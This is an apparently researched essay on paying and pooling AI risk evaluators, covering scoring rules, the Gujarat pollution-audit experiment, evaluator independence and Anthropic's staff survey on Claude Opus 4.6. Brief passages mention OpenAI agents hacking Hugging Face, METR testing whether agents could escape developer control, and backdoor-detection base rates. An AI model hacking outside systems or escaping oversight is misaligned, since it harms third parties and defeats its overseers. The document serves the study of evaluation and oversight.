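If the developer explains the payments carefully, the reports may become less accurate. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the effect of explaining incentives, using a version of the Brier score in which a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, even people who dislike gambling do best under this rule by reporting honestly. But participants who received information about the incentives gave false reports more often than those who didn't, and the false reports leaned toward the middle of the scale. When the researchers let people choose directly among the possible payments, most didn't pick the one that was best for them in theory.

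If evaluators' reports leaned toward the middle, the match formula would give badly distorted results. Suppose C believes the risk is 4% but reports 6%, and gives the correct match probability of 92.47%. The developer would calculate a total count of 2 instead of 50. After she subtracted the two imaginary tests, C would appear to have done no testing.

In *The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses*, Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin (2015) asked people a simpler question, letting them make two guesses at a number and paying them according to how close the nearer guess was. Someone nearly certain should put the guesses close together and spread them out when less sure. If the person's belief is a bell curve, or any other symmetric distribution with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upward), the best guesses are its 25th and 75th percentiles, so the true value should fall between them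 half the time.

To see why, suppose the two guesses are equally far from the center of the belief. The lower guess then has to cover only the lower half of the possible values. The average distance from a point to a set of values is smallest at their median, and the median of the lower half is the 25th percentile of the whole.

The researchers recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess how many dots were in a picture. The first experiment compared single guesses with pairs of guesses from the same person. The researchers used the midpoint of each pair as the person's estimate and gave more weight to people whose two guesses were close together. For pictures with more than 50 dots, the weighted estimates had significantly lower errors than unweighted single guesses. This excludes the 29 of 200 participants who ran out of points. With them included, the improvement was still significant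 for medians but not for averages.

In the second experiment, the true number fell between the two guesses only 37.7% of the time, so people put their guesses too close together. When people were asked for a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer, the figure was 39.5%, which is not clearly better. Ugander and colleagues point out that if everyone is overconfident to the same degree, the relative weights don't change.

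That doesn't protect the developer if she asks for two guesses at the number of failures in 100 fresh runs. B should answer about 16 and 24, and she would calculate a total count of about 80 from those guesses. A's guesses should be about twice as far apart. The gap also has to allow for chance variation among the 100 runs, so even someone certain of the rate would answer about 17.3 and 22.7. If B were as overconfident as the dot-guessers, and this were entirely due to too narrow a gap, B would answer about 17.2 and 22.8. Before any rounding, the developer would then calculate a total count of about 1,900 instead of 100 for B, and about 175 instead of 50 for C. The pooled estimate for B and C would rise from 14.2% to 18.6%, and she would think it rested on about 2,000 tests instead of 146.

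### Training a model on pairs of answers

Machine-learning researchers met a similar problem when they tried to train models to report how uncertain their probability estimates are. A training loss shapes a model's reports as a payment shapes an evaluator's, and the usual training data contain one answer per question. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in 2023 that losses on single answers can't reward accurate reports of that uncertainty.

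Two simple losses show what goes wrong. Suppose a model states a whole distribution for the failure rate, with mean m and variance v, and the result x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If the loss is the average squared error over that distribution, it equals

(m − x)² + v,

and the model always does best by setting v to zero, as if it were certain. If the loss is only (m − x)², v drops out and the model can state any spread it likes. Neither loss gives a model with 8 examples a reason to state a wider spread than a model with 98.

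The following year, Johnson and colleagues got around this with their method of training on pairs of answers. Step by step, it works as follows:

1. Collect two independent answers to each question, for example from two experts.
2. Train the model to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer together.
3. For a new question, record the probability p that the model gives to some answer.
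4. Show the model that answer as if an expert had given it, and record the probability q that a second expert would repeat it.
5. Compare p and q. If the model is well calibrated on pairs, a gap means there was something it didn't know.

A researcher can check calibration on pairs by counting. Among the questions for which a model gives a 5% chance that both experts say yes, both should say yes about 5% of the time. Johnson and colleagues proved that this ordinary calibration is equivalent to the kind they wanted, in which the model's stated uncertainty about the true probabilities matches how those probabilities vary.

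They also derived guaranteed ranges that hold for a belief of any shape, not only a Beta distribution. The variance of the belief is p(q − p), and at least 90% of any distribution lies within √10 standard deviations of its mean. For A, with a p of 20% and a q of 27.3%, the range is 20% plus or minus 38 percentage points. For B, it is plus or minus 13 points. The ranges are wide because they have to hold for every possible belief.

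Another guarantee concerns statistical hallucinations, Johnson and colleagues' term for answers that a model considers possible but no expert would ever give. The average of the true probability is p and the average of its square is pq, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the chance that the true probability is above zero is at least p²/(pq), or p/q. For the developer, A's answers imply at most a 27% chance that the model never fails, and B's imply at most 4%. For an evaluator with 100 clean tests, the upper limit is about 50%.

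Ahdritz and colleagues have since extended the idea from pairs to larger sets of answers, which still have to be independent.

### Language models and coin flips

All of this concerns models trained specifically to predict pairs. An AI evaluator is more likely to be a general language model that reads a test log and outputs a probability, so its answers depend on how it handles evidence in its prompt.

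In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed language models sequences of flips from biased coins and compared the models' probabilities for the next flip with the correct ones. The models often started with a biased prior, and telling them how the coin was biased changed their predictions less than showing them flips did. Once they had seen flips, their predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the remaining error came from the poor prior rather than the updating.

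That is better than the students did, but the developer still has a problem because she subtracts a prior she assumes everyone shares. If a language model starts with the equivalent of ten imaginary heads, she has to subtract those ten instead of her own two. The error matters most after a few tests and less as the log gets longer.

A different error would get worse with longer logs. If a model gave each result only 99% of the weight of the one after it, a log of 98 tests would count as about 63, and no log could count as more than 100. At 90%, the limit would be 10, and B's 98 tests and C's 48 would count almost equally. The developer can check for this error by moving the failures from the start of a log to the end, which shouldn't change the model's answer.

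A language model that can run code could avoid both errors by counting the k failures in n tests and computing (1 + k)/(2 + n). Its report would then be as accurate as its count, and the developer could ask for the count directly.

### Testing evaluators on samples of known size

Before relying on the evaluators' reports, the developer could give each evaluator invented test logs, ask the same questions she plans to ask about the real model, and compare the answers with the correct ones.

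The weight on the prior, λ, is probably the easiest thing to correct. The developer can tell an evaluator that 10% of models have a backdoor and that a test with 80% accuracy has flagged this one, then ask how likely it is to have a backdoor. The correct answer is 30.8%, and an answer of 60% implies a λ of about 0.45. The box experiment used a set of such questions to estimate each person's λ, which took about 33 minutes and cost about $8 per person. The developer can then replace mλ in the pooling formula with the sum of the evaluators' λs. This won't help much with people who follow no consistent rule, and more than half of the answers in that experiment were outside the range that the model of base-rate neglect allows.

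She can also correct consistent overconfidence, though less exactly. If the truth falls between an evaluator's two guesses 38% of the time instead of 50%, she can widen the gap between the guesses by a little over a third before working out the count. She would need roughly 65 practice questions per evaluator to tell 38% from 50% reasonably confidently. Even then, the measured 38% could easily be off by six points, which would make B's recovered count about 50 or about 230 instead of 100.

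Insensitivity to sample size is harder still to undo. If the log-odds in someone's answers grow only as the number of tests to the power 0.17, the developer has to raise them to a power of nearly 6 to get back to the number of tests. A 10% error in the log-odds then becomes a 75% error in the count. The extreme disbelief in large numbers causes the same difficulty. B's total count of 100 comes out as 9.0, which the developer can convert back to 100 if she knows the bias exactly. But if B's answer came out as 9.5, the same conversion would give 209. Practice logs would at least show her whether an evaluator's answers hardly change between 48 tests and 98. If so, she should stop trying to infer the count from them.

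The developer could also use the evaluators' track records instead of their statements about their own certainty. Johnson and colleagues show that for yes-or-no answers, paired results are enough to put limits on the true probabilities even when the model is badly calibrated. The developer would take all the past models to which an evaluator gave a 20% risk, run each one twice more, and count how often both runs failed. Both runs will fail for 5.5% of the models if the evaluator usually knows as much as A, and for 4.2% if the evaluator usually knows as much as B. She would need about 1,100 models with the same 20% estimate to tell these rates apart. A company that trains a classifier can collect that many examples, but no testing firm has a record that long.

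Evaluators know when they are practicing, so someone who wants extra influence later could pretend to be unsure about the invented practice logs. The developer would conclude that this evaluator understates their evidence, and would scale up every count they reported afterwards. She can reduce the temptation by paying for accuracy on the practice questions, where she knows the correct answers without waiting for a fresh run. Even an honest evaluator may behave differently with real tests. A practice log states the number of tests and failures plainly, while someone who has spent a week red-teaming a model may remember the three alarming failures better than the hundreds of runs in which nothing happened.

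## Paying auditors for accuracy: the pollution audits of Gujarat

A testing firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to report a low risk, whatever its tests found. Auditors who measure factory pollution have the same incentive. In a large field experiment described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to change how auditors were chosen and paid, then checked whether their reports became more truthful.

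### How plants bought their audits

From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit an audit every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

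Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but doing the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged less than the measurements cost were presumably making up some of the readings.

Repeat measurements by independent engineers supported this conclusion. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a figure just under the limit was cheaper than documenting a low one. A narrow spread of reports can be a sign that evaluators did little testing, and it was a strong sign in Gujarat.

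### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
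- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers measured plants under both sets of rules:

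| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' and engineers' readings, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The new rules changed how the same firms reported, and didn't just attract more honest firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. The same comparison using the engineers' measurements gives a result in the same direction, but it is less certain because few plants had both kinds of reading.

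Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

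### How much of this was accuracy pay?

The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all of it. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in business unless auditors were assigned at random.

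Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the timing gives a hint of its effect. In the first year, auditors under the new rules already reported more pollution than those under the old rules, but their readings fell from season to season, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began, their readings jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to those of auditors under the old rules. The jump remained when the researchers allowed for more complicated trends.

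This is decent but not experimental evidence that the bonus mattered. The researchers had also applied the pay formula to each auditor's first-year readings, to show how they would measure accuracy. An auditor who learned from this that its figures were far too low might have corrected them even without a bonus. There were also no matching repeat measurements at plants under the old rules until late in the second year, so the jump in reported readings only suggests that they became more accurate.

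Higher pay alone probably did little. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price.

### Removing an outside interest instead of outbidding it

In AI evaluation, fresh runs correspond to the engineers' repeat measurements. The hope of being hired again is an outside interest, meaning anything an evaluator stands to gain or lose from a report apart from the score.

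Suppose the developer pays S dollars per unit of Brier score, and lowering the reported risk earns the evaluator w dollars per unit from somewhere else. An evaluator who believes p and reports r then expects

S × [p² − (r − p)²] − wr,

plus a constant. The slope in r is −2S(r − p) − w, which is zero when

r = p − w/(2S).

If the score pays $1,000 per unit and an evaluator gains $1 for each percentage point they take off the reported risk (w = 100), they will report five points less than they believe, or zero if they believe the risk is below 5%. Evaluator A, who believes the risk is 20%, reports 15%, and C, who believes it is 4%, reports zero.

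Repeat business is more likely to depend on a threshold. Suppose the developer rehires only firms that report a risk below her 10% standard, and the next contract would bring A a profit of $5,000. Reporting just under 10% instead of 20% costs A $10 on average. To make that lie cost $5,000, she would have to pay $500,000 per unit, and A's payment would then vary by $200,000 depending on a single run. An evaluator who believes 11% needs to shade the report by only one point, and deterring that would take $50 million per unit. (Overstating the number of tests is cheaper still, as C's eighth of a cent showed.)

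It is much easier to remove the auditor's incentive to win the next contract. In Gujarat, auditors were assigned at random and paid centrally, so a lenient report no longer won them business from the plant. A bonus of a few hundred dollars may then have been enough to affect their reports, because they no longer had to risk losing a client to earn it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Gujarat's regulator collected the reports and had no obvious reason to want plants to look clean. An AI developer who collects reports on her own model is in the position of both the regulator and the plant. If she controls the central fund and assigns the evaluators, they still depend on her, so someone else would have to do both.

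Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, and more of them wanted to join than the study could use. A developer who needs specialists in biological weapons may find only one or two suitable teams.

Risk estimates are also harder to check than pollution readings. If an auditor reports particles just under the limit and an engineer finds three times as much ten days later, the report is probably false. But an evaluator's estimate of a 4% risk may still be right even if the one fresh run fails. The developer needs many fresh runs to catch a false probability, and for a catastrophe that has never happened she may have none.

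The auditors also didn't have to reveal how much evidence they had. The rules fixed the number of visits, and the auditors reported readings without saying how sure they were. The experiment therefore supports paying for accuracy as part of a wider reform, but it doesn't test whether payment can get evaluators to reveal how many tests they ran.

The bonus wasn't a proper scoring rule, either. It averaged the differences between an auditor's readings and the repeat readings, so an auditor who was too high on one pollutant and too low on another could look accurate. It also ranked auditors against one another, so half would still have earned the top rate if they had all lied to the same degree. A developer who copied the Gujarat reform would do better to pay each evaluator for accuracy on a fixed scale.

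### How many tests a payment buys

Even an evaluator with no outside interest has to decide when to stop testing. With the uniform prior, we can calculate exactly how much each further test adds to the expected Brier score.

An honest evaluator with estimate p expects a score of p². Before any tests, the average of p² over all the estimates they might reach equals the square of the average estimate plus the variance of the estimates. The average is 1/2, and after n tests the variance is n/[12(n + 2)], so the expected score is

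1/4 + n/[12(n + 2)].

One more test raises this by

(n + 1)/[12(n + 3)] − n/[12(n + 2)] = [(n + 1)(n + 2) − n(n + 3)] / [12(n + 2)(n + 3)].

The top of the last fraction simplifies to 2, which leaves

1/[6(n + 2)(n + 3)].

At $1,000 per unit and $1 per test, an evaluator who has to choose the number of tests in advance keeps adding tests while the next one is worth at least $1. After 10 tests, the next is worth 1,000/(6 × 12 × 13), or $1.07. After 11, it is worth 1,000/(6 × 13 × 14), or 92 cents. The evaluator therefore chooses 11.

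To make 98 tests worthwhile for the evaluator, the developer would have to pay $59,400 per unit, even though the tests cost only $98 in total. An evaluator who then reported a 20% risk would receive about $24,000 more if the single fresh run failed than if it passed. Averaging the score over a hundred fresh runs would make the payment vary less, but it wouldn't change the expected value of a test. If the developer can inspect the test logs, she can pay for the 98 tests directly, much as Gujarat's flat fee covered the cost of measuring.

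#### Stopping early on safe models

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) includes 2021 work by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg on almost exactly this problem. In their model, an expert can flip a coin of unknown bias as many times as they like today, at a fixed cost per flip, and is scored on a prediction of one flip tomorrow. The expert can look at the results so far before deciding whether to flip again.

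The results matter because they affect how far another test could move the estimate. After n tests, a failure would raise an estimate of p by (1 − p)/(n + 3), and a pass would lower it by p/(n + 3). The expected gain in Brier score is the average of the squared change, which is

p(1 − p)/(n + 3)².

This is largest near 50% and shrinks toward zero for a model that seems safe. On the same terms as before, an evaluator whose results are evenly split runs 13 tests. One who sees no failures stops after seven tests and reports a risk of 11%, or after eight and reports 10%, depending on how far ahead they plan. Neither figure is below the developer's 10% standard, so no single evaluator paid this way would clear a model, however safe it was.

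The developer could switch to the logarithmic score. To compare scoring rules fairly, Neyman scales them so that, on average, each pays someone who knows the rate exactly the same amount more than someone who knows nothing. At $1,000 per unit of Brier score, that difference is about $83. Under a logarithmic score scaled to match, an evaluator who sees no failures runs 11 tests and reports 7.7%, which is low enough for release. When tests are very cheap compared with the stakes, the number of tests hardly depends on the failure rate under the logarithmic score, but falls as the rate approaches zero under the Brier score.

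The choice of rule matters less when error is averaged over all failure rates. Neyman and his coauthors worked out the best rule for several measures of error. When tests are cheap, the average absolute error is about 7% lower with the logarithmic score than with the Brier score, and about 9% lower with the best rule. No rule is best for every purpose. Rules that reward precision near 0% and 100% allow larger errors in the middle, and the Brier score is close to the best when avoiding very large errors matters most.

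Raising the stakes improves accuracy slowly. The value of the next test falls with the square of the number already run, so quadrupling the stakes only doubles the number of tests. Error falls with the square root of the number of tests, so halving it takes four times as many tests, and the developer has to multiply the stakes by sixteen to get them.

#### Evaluators with different costs

Some evaluators can test much more cheaply than others. A team with an automated test suite might pay ten cents per run, while a team that writes every prompt by hand might pay $10. At $1,000 per unit of Brier score, they would choose very different numbers of tests:

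| Cost per test | Tests chosen in advance | Expected score payment, minus testing costs |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 39 | $325 |
| $1 | 11 | $310 |
| $10 | 2 | $272 |

If the developer charged everyone $300 to take part, only the two cheaper teams would join.

*Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2007) describes a betting platform that selects participants in a related way. People decide whether to pay for information, report a forecast and choose how much to bet on it. The size of the bet indicates how precise their information is, and the mechanism selects people who can get relatively precise information at lower cost. It addresses both hidden effort and hidden evidence. It can't help with a single pass/fail run, though, because A and B expect the same return from any bet on it.

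Selecting for low cost also has a drawback for the developer when tests differ in kind, because the $10 prompts may find failures that the ten-cent ones miss.

### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

Until recently, AI companies decided for themselves whether to hire outside evaluators. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits. The Decoder quoted him at the time as complaining that nobody was forcing companies to work with third parties.

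That is starting to change. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. These rules help evaluators find out the truth. But Gujarat also required independent audits, and if the developer picks its auditor, the auditor still has a reason to keep its client happy.

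Some evaluators refuse money from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI agents could escape their developers' control, relies mainly on donations. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts large amounts of free model use. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. MINT Research reports that AVERI also refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. AVERI took no payment for testing one of Google's Gemini models in August 2026, in a trial that hid the test questions from Google.

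An evaluator that refuses payment removes one outside interest but still needs access to models. METR lists eleven model evaluations for 2025 and 2026, eight of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three were of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and METR did them without any company's involvement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the effects of this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and confidential information for the assessment. They could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could have confidential details removed. METR says its need for good working relationships affected the design of the process and how hard it pushed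 back on those removals. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it invented results as Gujarat's auditors did, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back has an outside interest even if it is unpaid.

A company can also influence an evaluation by helping to decide what it covers. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to MINT Research, the scope METR agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose during training.

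Brundage has suggested paying for audits from a pool of industry money, or letting companies pay for their auditors but not choose them. Both ideas resemble the Gujarat reform, but the researchers there raised the central fund themselves, so their experiment didn't test whether an industry that supplies the money would let someone else choose the auditor.

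## Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the job of an entry-level researcher, and it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 members of its technical staff. They had used the model for different kinds of work, and presumably for different lengths of time, so Anthropic was in the position of a developer pooling the judgments of 16 evaluators.

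The question came from the company's safety policy. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company must then show that it has identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

### Why Anthropic asked people

Anthropic had built automated tests for this threshold, reasoning that a model that did badly on them couldn't be close to the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model did too well on most of these tests for them to still be useful. In one, it had to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions)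 and a 190-fold speedup with the standard one. In a set of small research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit for ruling the threshold out.

High scores on short, well-defined tests didn't prove that the model could do the job, which is neither short nor well defined. Anthropic argued that measuring the model's real effect on research inside the company could take fewer resources and be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It described the survey as a first, qualitative step toward doing this.

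Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, reports a survey of 18 people among the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance. It explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people without much experience of a model can't have an informed opinion of it. This is a sensible trade-off, but it makes the undisclosed amount of testing matter more, because someone who has used the model every day for weeks and someone who has tried it for an afternoon can give the same answer.

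### How five answers changed

The main question was whether modest improvements to the scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%.

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
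| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had not answered "unlikely" because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

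Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, summarized the survey in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five participants had not directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR, which was reviewing this part of the report, that the person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), omits this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

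One missing answer out of 16 changes little, but following up with only one side could change the result much more. Suppose one person in five, whatever their first answer, would switch sides if a colleague asked them to think again. If Anthropic asks only the five who said replacement was likely or already possible, about four of them still think so. If it asks all 16, the total is about six, because two of the other eleven switch the other way. METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think this pressure was strong here, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

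### METR's other objections

METR rated the follow-ups, the small sample and the wording as minor issues. Anthropic had titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level the threshold would trigger, and told staff it would help rule that level in or out. The main question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

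It considered the range of answers a significant issue. If all 16 people answer "unlikely", each could put the probability anywhere from 0% to 50%. A company trying to show that a risk is very low needs to know where in that range their estimates fall.

The wide range also hides evidence that would matter once pooled. Suppose everyone starts by giving the model a 5% chance of being able to replace a researcher, and three people independently see something that multiplies the odds by four. Each now puts the chance at 17% and still answers "unlikely", but their combined evidence justifies 77%. A cut-off at 5%, where everyone started, would have revealed the change, as it does in votes about a backdoor.

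METR also doubted that staff could judge the question accurately, especially when they had to guess how well a model might perform with better tools and hadn't used it much. It cited its own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers. In the first, which used early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences between jobs, but nobody can tell how much comes from error.

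METR's remaining objections concerned what the answers could prove even if they were accurate. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other sciences, and METR wanted an explicit argument for doing so. METR also objected that AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing anybody. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, the danger could arise even though every respondent truthfully answered "unlikely".

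METR advised Anthropic to:

- let people answer with any percentage, or at least add an option such as "below 1%";
- survey more people, and describe what access each had to the model and for how long;
- use neutral wording;
- track other signs of progress, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

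Anthropic also disclosed its doubts in the system card, where it called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it expected a model to cross the threshold soon. It had decided to prepare the sabotage risk report that crossing it would have required, and it already had the required level of security. So a wrong answer from the survey would not have removed either safeguard.

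### A survey that Anthropic could score

Percentages would be better than boxes, but Anthropic still couldn't pay for accuracy, because nothing would happen after three months to settle whether the model could have replaced someone. It could instead ask staff to predict something that it can observe:

1. Anthropic lists the work that entry-level researchers finished in the past three months and draws 260 tasks from it at random.
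2. It sets 100 tasks aside and gives each of the 16 staff ten of the others to try with the model.
3. Each person predicts how many of the 100 held-out tasks the model will complete, and says how sure they are.
4. The model attempts those 100 tasks. Reviewers who don't know whether a person or the model did the work decide whether each result is acceptable.
5. Anthropic scores each prediction on the actual total, works out how much evidence each one implies, and pools them.

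The measured success rate depends heavily on how tasks are drawn. Suppose nine tasks in ten take two hours and the tenth takes 40, and the model completes 95% of the short tasks and 15% of the long ones. If every task is equally likely to be drawn, the success rate is 87%. If a task's chance of being drawn is proportional to its length, the rate is 40%, because the long tasks make up more than two thirds of the working time. A company asking about replacement should weight the draw by hours.

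Suppose the model then completes 48 of the 160 trial tasks. With a uniform prior, someone who saw three successes in ten trials expects 33 successes in the held-out batch, with a standard deviation of about 14. Pooling the trials and counting the shared prior once gives an estimate of (1 + 48)/(2 + 160), or 30.2%, and reduces the standard deviation for the batch to about 6.

This assumes that everyone's tasks come from the whole company. If people test only their own team's work and success rates vary between teams with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the 160 trials give about as much information as 80 independent ones. Assigning tasks from across the company would avoid this loss, but an infrastructure engineer may be a poor judge of a research result, so each team might have to judge its own tasks even if someone else runs them.

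The staff's predictions may be the least valuable part of the exercise. If the model completes 31 of the 100 held-out tasks, Anthropic can estimate its success rate with a standard deviation of 4.6 points without asking anyone. Adding the 160 trials reduces that to 2.8. Predictions are more useful for projects that take weeks, where the company can run only a few trials. For those, it could give more weight to people who had predicted well on shorter tasks, though it's uncertain whether they would also predict well on longer ones. Staff may also care more about the model's release than about a bonus for accuracy, an outside interest like the one Gujarat's auditors had.

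#### What a batch of tasks can't settle

The new survey measures how much of an entry-level researcher's recent work the model can do today, with today's tools. The original question asked for more than that:

| Part of the original question | Can a held-out batch answer it? |
|---|---|
| Can the model do the tasks now? | Yes, for tasks that reviewers can judge |
| Could better tools make it able to within three months? | Only if someone improves the tools and runs a new batch |
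| Could it manage the job without supervision? | Partly, if the batch includes long projects |
| Would that count as replacing a researcher? | No, the company has to define this first |

Anthropic could ask for a forecast of a second batch, to be run three months later, and pay for it then. But if nobody works on the tools in the meantime, a low score would be weak evidence of what was possible. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its next model, the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, only two months after the one for Opus 4.6, and engineers may not want to spend the third month improving tools for the older model. All 16 forecasts would also depend on the same uncertain event. Running a thousand tasks would measure the later success rate more precisely, but would still give only one example of how much three months of work on the tools can achieve.

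Success on separate tasks doesn't show that a model can do a job, either. If a project has ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and the model has an independent 90% chance of completing each, it finishes the project only about 35% of the time. The staff said Opus 4.6 was weakest at managing ambiguous, week-long work and at understanding the company's priorities. To prepare a task for the batch, someone has to write down what counts as success, which removes some of the ambiguity the model would face in the real job.

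Even with accurate predictions, Anthropic would still have to define replacement. It might require that the model do 95% of the work, or that a manager would rather have the model than a new hire.

### Asking for hours, counts and logs

A simpler approach is to ask each person how many hours they used the model, how many tasks they gave it, how many it completed without help and which version they used. According to the Risk Report, some of the use staff described was of earlier versions. They could also attach their logs. Anthropic may not need to ask about hours, because the report lists automatic monitoring of staff's Claude Code sessions as a safeguard.

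With accurate logs, the company could add up the results and wouldn't need a second fresh run or a match probability to work out how much testing lay behind an answer. But ordinary use isn't a random sample of people's work. Suppose people give the model only the 40% of their tasks that seem to suit it, and it completes 80% of those but would complete 20% of the rest. Their logged success rate would be 80%, but the rate for all their work would be 44%. More logs of the same kind would make the company more confident in the 80% figure without bringing it closer to 44%.

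Logs also leave out tacit knowledge, which people can't easily write down. Some staff said Opus 4.6 had finished week-long tasks in less than a day "with some human handholding". A log would show the finished task, but might not show that the engineer noticed the model going wrong and knew which file to point it to. When other staff said the model lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions, they were summarizing many small impressions that nobody had recorded as a pass or a failure.

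Even a complete count can be hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use the growth in Anthropic's code to infer how much AI speeds up the company's researchers, and noted that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can only double code output. If people instead use the saved time to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before, code output can grow much faster without an equal speedup in research.

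Confidentiality is a problem mainly when evaluators work for someone else. A firm that tests whether a model helps with biological weapons can't share its successful prompts, and a customer may not let it share private files. The firm can still report how many tests it ran and how many failed, which is enough for pooling if the tests are independent and equally hard. But the developer then has to take those claims on trust, too.

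#### Rewarding real data

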